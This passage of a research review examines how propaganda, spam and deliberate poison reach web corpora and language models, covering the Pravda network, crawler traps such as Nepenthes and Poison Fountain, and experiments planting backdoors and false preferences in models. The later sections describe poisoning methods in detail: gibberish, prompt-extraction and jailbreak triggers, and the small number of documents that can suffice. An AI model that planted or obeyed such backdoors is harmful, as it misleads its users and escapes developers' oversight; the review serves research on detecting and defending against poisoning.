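| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | None of the text |
| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Articles without text, and readable press releases | No articles, but one press release almost word for word |

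The RT result shows that Russian state media reached a major model's training data, but not which copy the model learned from, because other sites could have republished the article. The result also covers only one article, which is too little to estimate how much of RT's output the model absorbed.

DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) links Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news organisations, to the Social Design Agency. The agency, which later made plans to influence chatbots, was thus connected with a site whose text Llama could not reproduce. DFRLab correctly concluded that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a site is in the training data, since Meta filters its data. But Llama's failure to reproduce the text doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed the site.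 Models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data, and 10,000 captures spread over many articles might include only a few copies of each. Llama could have been trained on the site and learned its claims without being able to reproduce its sentences.

Google's threat researchers identified Glassbridge in 2024 as a group that distributes Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl did not capture the text of Glassbridge's articles because the group's pages load it with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found no article text in any of them.

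Glassbridge's press releases load without a script, and Llama could complete one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also reproduced company phone numbers and addresses from other announcements. But press releases are meant to be copied, and a distribution service had also carried CGTN's, so Llama may never have been trained on Glassbridge's version.

### The count of 306 domains

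An earlier search by Brandizzi, who had worked on training the multilingual language model Teuken, produced much larger numbers. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for pages from 306 domains listed by DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future, and found 1,966,501 matching documents for 2024 alone. The search left out English pages because including them would have needed too much computing power.

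The domains almost certainly include newspapers unconnected to the network. Brandizzi counted 3,783 documents for 2013 and 879,992 for 2020, but the network's country sites did not exist until 2023. Ukrainian made up 34.11 percent of the documents and Slovak 33.57 percent. Ukraine has a large independent news site called Ukrainska Pravda, and one of Slovakia's main daily newspapers is called Pravda. Including these two would explain both the early dates and the languages, but Brandizzi's post does not list the domains, so readers cannot check.

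Brandizzi acknowledges that many of the documents are not propaganda. To estimate how many are, Brandizzi used a model to compare each document's meaning with phrases such as "special military operation" and "NATO aggression". By this measure, 2.68 percent of the documents were hardcore propaganda. If that share held for 2024, it would come to about 53,000 documents. Even this may be an overestimate, since Ukrainian newspapers use much of the same language when they report on the war or rebut Russian claims.

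The search of a finished corpus has the same problem. Brandizzi looked for the domains in Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, and found 21,998 documents in its high-quality part (30 per million) and 6,920 in its low-quality part (2 per million). Brandizzi suspected that the filters were failing to recognise subtle propaganda. But if most of the documents came from real newspapers, the filters were giving good scores to professional journalism. If the 2.68 percent figure applied to both parts, there would be about 775 propaganda documents among roughly four billion.

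A researcher could settle much of this by repeating the count with only the network's confirmed domains, using the dataset of the network's articles that CheckFirst already publishes.

### Do chatbots repeat the network's claims?

Most of the public alarm about the network came from tests of chatbots. For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 percent of responses, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the ten cited articles from the network.

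In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied that such answers are rare. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to evade chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn about it.

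In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions that they wrote or took from NewsGuard's report. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers (8 percent), and four of those used the citation to support a false claim.

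All 34 citations came from questions about details that mainstream media had hardly covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely written about. If a chatbot searches for such a subject, it may find only the network's pages.

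Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network. Those 28 were more than a quarter of all Copilot's answers. None of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers cited the network. The risk of citing it depended heavily on the chatbot, probably because the chatbots search differently.

The data void explanation fits the citations well, but it is a weaker argument against grooming. Citations come from retrieval, so their number is almost no evidence about training. The false answers are more relevant, and 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited the network. Those claims could have come from training, from pages Gemini did not cite, or from guessing. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out guessing.

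An operator could also fill data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network does this, because it copies pro-Kremlin news on every subject instead of concentrating on obscure ones. But copying news on every subject still fills the voids, whether or not anyone intends it.

Tests from 2026 give equally varied results. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reported that the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned Russian organisation. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects it chose because they were data voids.

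| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33.55% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Broad and obscure claims from the network | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About one in six supported the claim, 52% debunked it |
| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

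The tests' questions and scoring differ too much to tell from the figures whether chatbots have become better or worse. GDI's 70 percent is high partly because it includes answers that added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about a third of all its answers.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, as Russian state media reported in July 2026. GDI considers the claim false. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes stated it as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it. The claim is so recent that the models almost certainly found it by searching the web. GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, but appeared for only one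 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is small. Sites that were not on the list may have carried the same claims.

Search also gives users direct access to state media. In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots offered content from EU-sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). None of these results shows that the network has reached training data. The Llama experiment is a better way to test this, and researchers could repeat it with a newer base model and include Pravda's own articles.

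### State media outside the network

Russian state news can reach training data without the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for state-owned and state-influenced media and found 118 million articles. FineWeb has 8.26 million English pages from state-controlled Russian outlets. Many are repeat captures, and removing repeats would cut the full set of 118 million articles by about half. Half of the 8.26 million pages would still be about 100 times the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, and the state outlets' pages have already passed FineWeb's filters.

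In English, the network adds very little to the Russian state news that developers already collect. It could add more in languages with less text. State media supply 7.8 percent of FineWeb2's Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of its Uyghur pages, although these pages come from the outlets themselves, not the network.

Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English state media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Editorially independent state media, such as the BBC, supplied the rest. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers, so their pages fell several-fold while the controlled outlets' pages changed far less. These figures apply 2025 classifications to every year. With 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media as a whole still fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages.

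The best evidence that copying carries state news into models comes from China. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent.

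Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the documents. Commercial models had apparently learned such text too. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases.

Waight and colleagues also tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. The extra training used only one kind of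 text, so the result does not show what the same articles would do when mixed into trillions of other tokens.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote the articles for its own citizens, and other sites copied them. If the Pravda network influences a future model, the result will likewise depend little on what its operators intended.

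Some developers already exclude the network. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, and blocked the network's domains along with others that EU law restricts. Its developers still found pro-Russian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted that text into 200 groups by subject and removed the groups about war, geopolitics, history and LGBT issues, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that this may also have removed useful material and have not tested whether it made the model's answers less biased.

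## What other junk or altered text has been traced into corpora and models?

Common Crawl holds thousands of the Pravda network's articles, but nobody has traced one into a model. Researchers have traced some other junk text further. They found a page of deliberately generated gibberish in FineWeb, and several models can reproduce a nonsense phrase that began as a scanning error.

None of these cases clearly shows that an altered mirror changed a model. To establish that, a researcher would have to find the altered copy in a model's training data and show that the model repeats the alteration while a similar model trained without the copy does not.

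| Junk text | Why it exists | How far researchers traced it | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania, an invented disease | A test of chatbots | Public web pages | Chatbots repeated it, at first almost certainly from web searches |
| Faulty text and code from Poison Fountain | Sabotage | Common Crawl | None shown |
| Gibberish from the crawler trap Nepenthes | Wasting crawlers' time, and sabotage | FineWeb | None shown |
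| Chinese gambling and pornography slogans | Search spam | The text behind a model's vocabulary | Whole slogans became single tokens |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Scanning and translation errors | GPT-3 and later models | Models complete passages with the phrase |

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition, bixonimania, to show students how information gets into language models. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 Osmanovic Thunström's team described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

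Anyone who read the papers could tell they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the text stated that the entire paper was made up. Osmanovic Thunström said in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the papers also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, for which the planted pages were practically the only source. Others followed questions about discoloured eyelids, a topic with plenty of real medical information available to the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström recalled that the chatbots suggested real conditions first,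 and bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out.

Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment with Common Crawl in mind, but thought that the preprints would not get into language models and doubted that a few blog posts would be enough, so the chatbots' answers were a surprise. The dates make it very unlikely that the first answers came from training on Common Crawl's copies. The first blog post appeared in the middle of March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. For a chatbot to learn the word in pretraining by the end of April, the crawl, training and release would all have had to happen within about six weeks. A search engine can find a new page in days, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Osmanovic Thunström also told Scientific American that the chatbots picked up the posts immediately, which fits retrieval much better than training.

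The answers from 2026 are harder to explain because they could have come from either training or web search. By then developers had had two years to train new models on the blog posts and preprints. They could also have used a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* that cited one of the preprints as real research, which the journal retracted in March 2026. Futurism reported that Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated the disease as real, and that ChatGPT called it probably made up and then, a few days later, real. Developers seldom retrain a model within days, so retraining is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's change. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, so ChatGPT may have searched the web on only one of the two occasions. Ordinary randomness in its answers could also explain the change.

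A researcher could separate the two routes with a fairly simple test: switch off web search and ask the same questions of models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. If only the newer models recognized the word, they probably learned it in training. Osmanovic Thunström described no such test in the interview, so it remains unclear which route produced the later answers.

### Poison Fountain

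Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage language models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that their website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity. The organisers are anonymous, and one told the technology site The Register that they work for major American AI companies. Landymore dates the launch to early January 2026, while Zhang and colleagues give December 2025.

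The project asks owners of ordinary websites to pass its faulty text and code to AI crawlers. A site owner can place hidden links to the material or set the site's server to send it to crawlers. The service generates the material centrally, so when the developer changes it, the change takes effect on every participating site at once. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

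The campaign looks small. Zhang and colleagues examined its Reddit community and found that the developer had written 53.6 percent of the posts whose author they could identify. They also searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities concerned with AI. Of the 3,312 posts that described a concrete action against AI, only 151 were about data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. People who discuss these tools disagree about whether the output would pass developers' filters. In 11 threads somebody asserted that it would, and in 16 somebody expected the filters to remove it.

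Zhang and colleagues investigated whether any of it had reached an archive. They gathered 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit, kept the eight that people had publicly identified as sources of generated text, and then downloaded and checked every page that Common Crawl had stored from those eight. The archive held output from three of them: Poison Fountain's own address, the developer's demonstration of Nepenthes, and the blogger's home-made trap. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from the three between January and June 2026, in 704 captures. If each of the six snapshots was as large as October's, those captures were about one in 18 million of the total.

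Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. One of the other five addresses belonged to a site owner who had joined the campaign independently, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The remaining four had no junk in the archive because one blocked AI crawlers, one sent them only "too many requests" errors, one built its pages in the reader's browser, and one was an ordinary blog.

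The evidence therefore shows that Common Crawl visited Poison Fountain itself, but not that the campaign works as planned. There may be participating sites that nobody mentioned on Reddit, but they would be hard to find because the service's text changes with every request.

The figure of 564 also undercounts junk from crawler traps in general. Common Crawl stored another 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of the Iocaine trap. Zhang and colleagues left these documents out of the main count because no Reddit post had disclosed the sites. Most of them probably matter little for training, since Iocaine's pages contain no article text.

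Another tool packages Poison Fountain's output as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, which could give poisoned code a different route into the many code corpora built from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues did not test that tool because they would have had to publish poisoned projects.

Nobody has trained a model on Poison Fountain's output and measured the result. Its errors vary from page to page, so they do not repeat any one false claim that a model could learn. Enough of these pages might make a model's code less reliable, but 14 documents are far too few.

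### Nepenthes and the page in FineWeb

Nepenthes is meant mainly to waste crawlers' time, but its developer, who goes by Aaron, also meant the gibberish it serves them to poison models. Aaron built it as a defence after Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to Aaron's site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. Aaron released it in January 2025.

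Zhang and colleagues measured how well a trap's maze of pages holds a crawler by running a copy of Iocaine on their own computer and comparing it with an ordinary site that had the same page size and number of links per page. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests. Such a crawl ends only when it reaches a limit set by the crawler's operator. Common Crawl's cap on pages per domain is probably one reason it captured the Nepenthes maze only 511 times in six months.

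The Nepenthes captures come from a demonstration site that is unusually open to crawlers. Aaron designed the trap for crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but the site's robots.txt file blocks only the download folders, so Common Crawl's crawler could enter the maze without breaking any rule. If other site owners block their mazes in robots.txt, Common Crawl will stay out, and the gibberish will reach only the crawlers that ignore the file.

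FineWeb's released version includes snapshots up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so it could not have included Poison Fountain's text. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in four of the 2025 snapshots. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those four snapshots. Of the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in those two, one was in FineWeb.

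The document's timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, which rules out a copy from another site. Its sentences join unrelated phrases about baseball and Las Vegas the way a Markov chain does. FineWeb's language classifier still labeled it English with a confidence of 0.985.

One page is about what the filter tests predicted. When Zhang and colleagues ran archived Nepenthes pages through their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0 percent survived. If each of the 36 pages had that chance independently, the probability of finding at least one in FineWeb would be

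$$1-(1-0.03)^{36} \approx 0.67$$

This agreement gives some reason to trust reproduced pipelines as a guide to finished corpora. The evidence is weak, though, because one survivor out of 36 is compatible with true survival rates from well below 1 percent to about 14 percent.

The page shows that a stranger can put deliberately worthless text into a major public corpus just by publishing it. It gives no reason to expect a change in any model, because it is one document among hundreds of millions and contains neither a trigger nor a claim that other pages repeat.

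### Spam in a model's vocabulary

Spammers on the Chinese web have affected a commercial model, apparently without trying to. Before pretraining, developers choose the tokens that the model will use. A common method starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. An entire phrase becomes one token only if it is extremely common in the sample.

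OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and publishes its vocabulary. The longest Chinese tokens in it include slogans for gambling and pornography sites. Tokens are built from strings that appear often in a sample of text, and people rarely use these slogans in everyday writing, so the sample must have contained a lot of spam. Removing duplicate documents would not necessarily have kept the slogans out, since the same slogan can appear on thousands of pages that otherwise differ.

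These tokens show that spam reached OpenAI's data in bulk, but they are weaker evidence about what GPT-4o learned. Developers can build the vocabulary from a different sample than the one they use for pretraining, and may filter the pretraining corpus more strictly. If they removed the spam at that stage, the model would have been trained on few examples of the tokens and might respond oddly when a user typed one. The vocabulary also does not identify the sites the slogans came from or show whether the model learned anything from the pages around them.

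### Vegetative electron microscopy

Scientists use scanning electron microscopes, but there is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy." A Russian chemist who investigates research fraud under a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it online in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that ignored the gap between the columns would have read the words as one phrase.

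Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They traced it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, gave models passages from those papers, and checked how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. With a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions were all forms of the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still made the mistake.

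This is much better evidence of training than the bixonimania answers. GPT-3 had no web search, so it could not have looked up the phrase when the researchers asked. A model is also unlikely to repeatedly produce a meaningless term instead of the name of a real instrument by chance.

The source of the phrase is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could do this only because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper named Common Crawl, as Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explained. But GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in other ways. It is more than 100 times larger, and larger models memorise more of their training data, which for GPT-3 also included two collections of books. BERT is an even weaker comparison, because it learned to fill in missing words, not to continue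 a passage.

Nobody has identified the page that GPT-3 learned the phrase from. It could have been a badly scanned copy of one of the 1950s papers, or one of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, that used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the Iranian uses to a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The scans are the more likely source, because the passages that led the models to produce the phrase in the test came from the 1950s papers. Finding the page would mean searching millions of gigabytes, which few researchers outside large companies can afford. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could have learned the phrase from more sources, because other papers had used it by the time those models were trained.

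By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Magazinov suspected that an AI model had put it into machine-written text, which other papers then plagiarised. That may be true of some, but a model cannot have put the phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers, which predate GPT-3. Many of the later papers also had Iranian authors. When the publisher MDPI corrected one, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", which is the correction a Farsi mistranslation would need. The growing number of papers is therefore poor evidence that models spread the phrase.

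Not all publishers recognised the error. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 after investigating several problems, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier at first defended another paper, about cellulose made by bacteria, telling Retraction Watch that its editor accepted the phrase as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures. Elsevier later issued a correction, but correcting the article does not change a model that has already learned the phrase.

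Of these cases, this one is closest to an altered mirror changing a model. The scans were copies of reliable papers, software changed a few words in them, and GPT-3 seems to have learned the changed version. But the test passages came from the papers where the error began, so the models may only have been completing memorised text. The test does not show that they would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student who asked how to examine a cell.

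## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a model?

Nobody knows how many copies of "vegetative electron microscopy" GPT-3's training data contained, so researchers measure how much poison it takes to change a model by training their own models on text that includes a known amount. The amount needed varies enormously with the attacker's aim. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In another, 250 documents did not create a more complicated backdoor in any model, and even 500,000 worked reliably only in the largest model and with one of two triggers.

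The researchers all added the poison directly to the training data, so their counts refer to documents that have already passed crawling, filtering and deduplication, not to pages on the web.

### The first pretraining experiments

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers at first mostly poisoned later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus, of which 0.1 percent, or 100 million, were poison. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

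| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Did it persist through post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Belief manipulation | Favours one product or a false fact | No | Yes |

Denial of service worked best, with poisoned models answering up to 100 percent of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present. Their answers were otherwise as coherent as those of clean models.

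To test belief manipulation, the team planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and false answers in 50 factual comparisons, such as the areas of two American states. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers when asked new questions about the same pairs.

The jailbreaking backdoor failed, perhaps because safety training teaches a model to refuse the requests that the backdoor is meant to let through. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour and often made their answers incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect their models were too weak to learn the intended response, so a more capable model might learn it.

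They also tried denial of service at lower rates. It clearly persisted at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001 percent.

Every model in these experiments trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In Dolma 3, a real corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, a fixed share of 0.001 percent would be about 59 million tokens, or 35,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each. If only the number of documents matters, about 600 of them, or one million tokens, would still be enough.

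### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two possibilities by giving larger models more clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, using different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

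The attack was again denial of service, because researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so gibberish scores high. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had noticeably deteriorated by then.

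With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000.

| Model size | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
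| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned documents in the training data was about 22 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

The 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results whether they trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text. This suggests that dilution had little effect even when the model stayed the same size. It also weakens one possible explanation, that more clean text dilutes the poison but larger models offset this by learning more from each example.

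One hundred of these documents contain 168,000 tokens, so the minimum for this attack is between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This also fits the earlier results of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found a clear effect with one million tokens and none with 100,000.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a model can learn, so Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in poisoned examples at rates between 0.1 and 5 percent. Copies that had processed the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the rate.

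A model processes training examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. When a batch held many poisoned examples, it took more of them in total to change the model. With batches of 1,024 examples that were all poison, it took four batches, or about 4,100 examples. The team suspects that changing the model takes a minimum number of adjustments as well as a minimum number of poisoned examples. Poison from scattered web pages would rarely be so concentrated. Timing made little difference, as four all-poison batches were enough whether they came a quarter of the way through training, halfway or almost at the end.

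The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a kind of post-training on selected examples. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the German backdoor passed 80 percent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three. They fitted a formula for the success rate *S*:

$$S = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for *β* shows that the number an attacker needs grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. For 80 percent success, going from 1,000 total examples to 100,000 raises that number by only about 17 percent. The team calls the number "near-constant" rather than constant because of this slow growth, though they acknowledge that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

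### What later training removes

After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though it had worked almost perfectly in every version at the start. They had only three versions to compare, too few to explain the difference.

Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained the model to answer German questions in English. This brought the success rate of Pythia's backdoor close to zero within 250 steps. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples lowered it to below 30 percent.

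Developers can use this remedy only against behaviour they expect. They routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to train against producing gibberish after a phrase they don't know about. This fits the results of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in which post-training removed the jailbreaking backdoor but not the denial-of-service one.

The finding about 250 documents has several limits. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training, although the 2024 experiments suggest that such a backdoor can survive it when the poison amounts to a million tokens. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model that DFRLab tested, and Dolma 3 has about 23 times as many tokens as their largest corpus. They did not run the poisoned documents through a curation pipeline or try to plant a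 false belief, which is what most altered copies would do if they had any effect.

### Planted preferences

In the second half of their study of planted comments, Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning could change a model's beliefs. They chose three pairs of rival companies: Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter.

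Each model's score compares the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted side with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent. The table shows how far the poison moved the largest model's score from that of a clean model.

| Poison rate | Poison tokens | Shift in the base model | Shift after post-training |
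|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The 520,000 tokens at the lowest rate are close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used, but the effect was much weaker. Their poison made a model produce gibberish when triggered. Here the score rose from 52.5 to 63.7 percent, so the base model still preferred the other side in more than a third of the tests. A hundred times as much poison raised the score by only another eight points.

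Post-training removed most of the shift. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs, 2.3 points is between one and two questions out of 60, which could be chance. The shift was positive at all three rates, though, so a small real effect is plausible.

Similar token totals can also come from very different numbers of documents. If these texts were about as long as the study's planted comments, each had around 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens would make roughly 10,000 passages, with each of the 40 texts repeated about 250 times. At one passage per page, that would take about 10,000 pages instead of 250.

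Graf and colleagues reported their results by poisoning rate, but their larger models had larger corpora, so the results can also be compared by the amount of poison. Each row below pairs two base models that had similar amounts of poison, with one model's poisoning rate ten times the other's.

| Poison tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | +9.5 (65 million parameters) | +11.1 (709 million) |
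| 520,000 to 600,000 | +16.0 (150 million) | +11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | +18.6 (65 million) | +17.6 (709 million) |
| 5.2 to 6 million | +20.1 (150 million) | +18.7 (1.3 billion) |

The two shifts in each row differ by at most five points, but at a fixed rate of 0.001 percent, the shift ranged from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift better than the rate does. This suggests that changing a model's beliefs also takes a near-constant amount of poison, but the evidence is weak because the models in each row also differ in size. The last two rows add little, since the effect seems to level off at about 20 points.

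The largest models kept the least of their shift after post-training. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model less than 15 percent. The format of the poison also mattered. Without the labels that marked the text as a conversation, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but after post-training it scored 0.3 points below the clean model. Of the formats tested, this one is the most like a sentence in an article, and so the closest to what an altered copy would contain.

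This effect is much less lasting than the one Zhang, Rando and colleagues found for belief manipulation in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, and the 2024 poison covered 100 comparisons instead of one, but nobody has tested which difference matters.

### False medical claims

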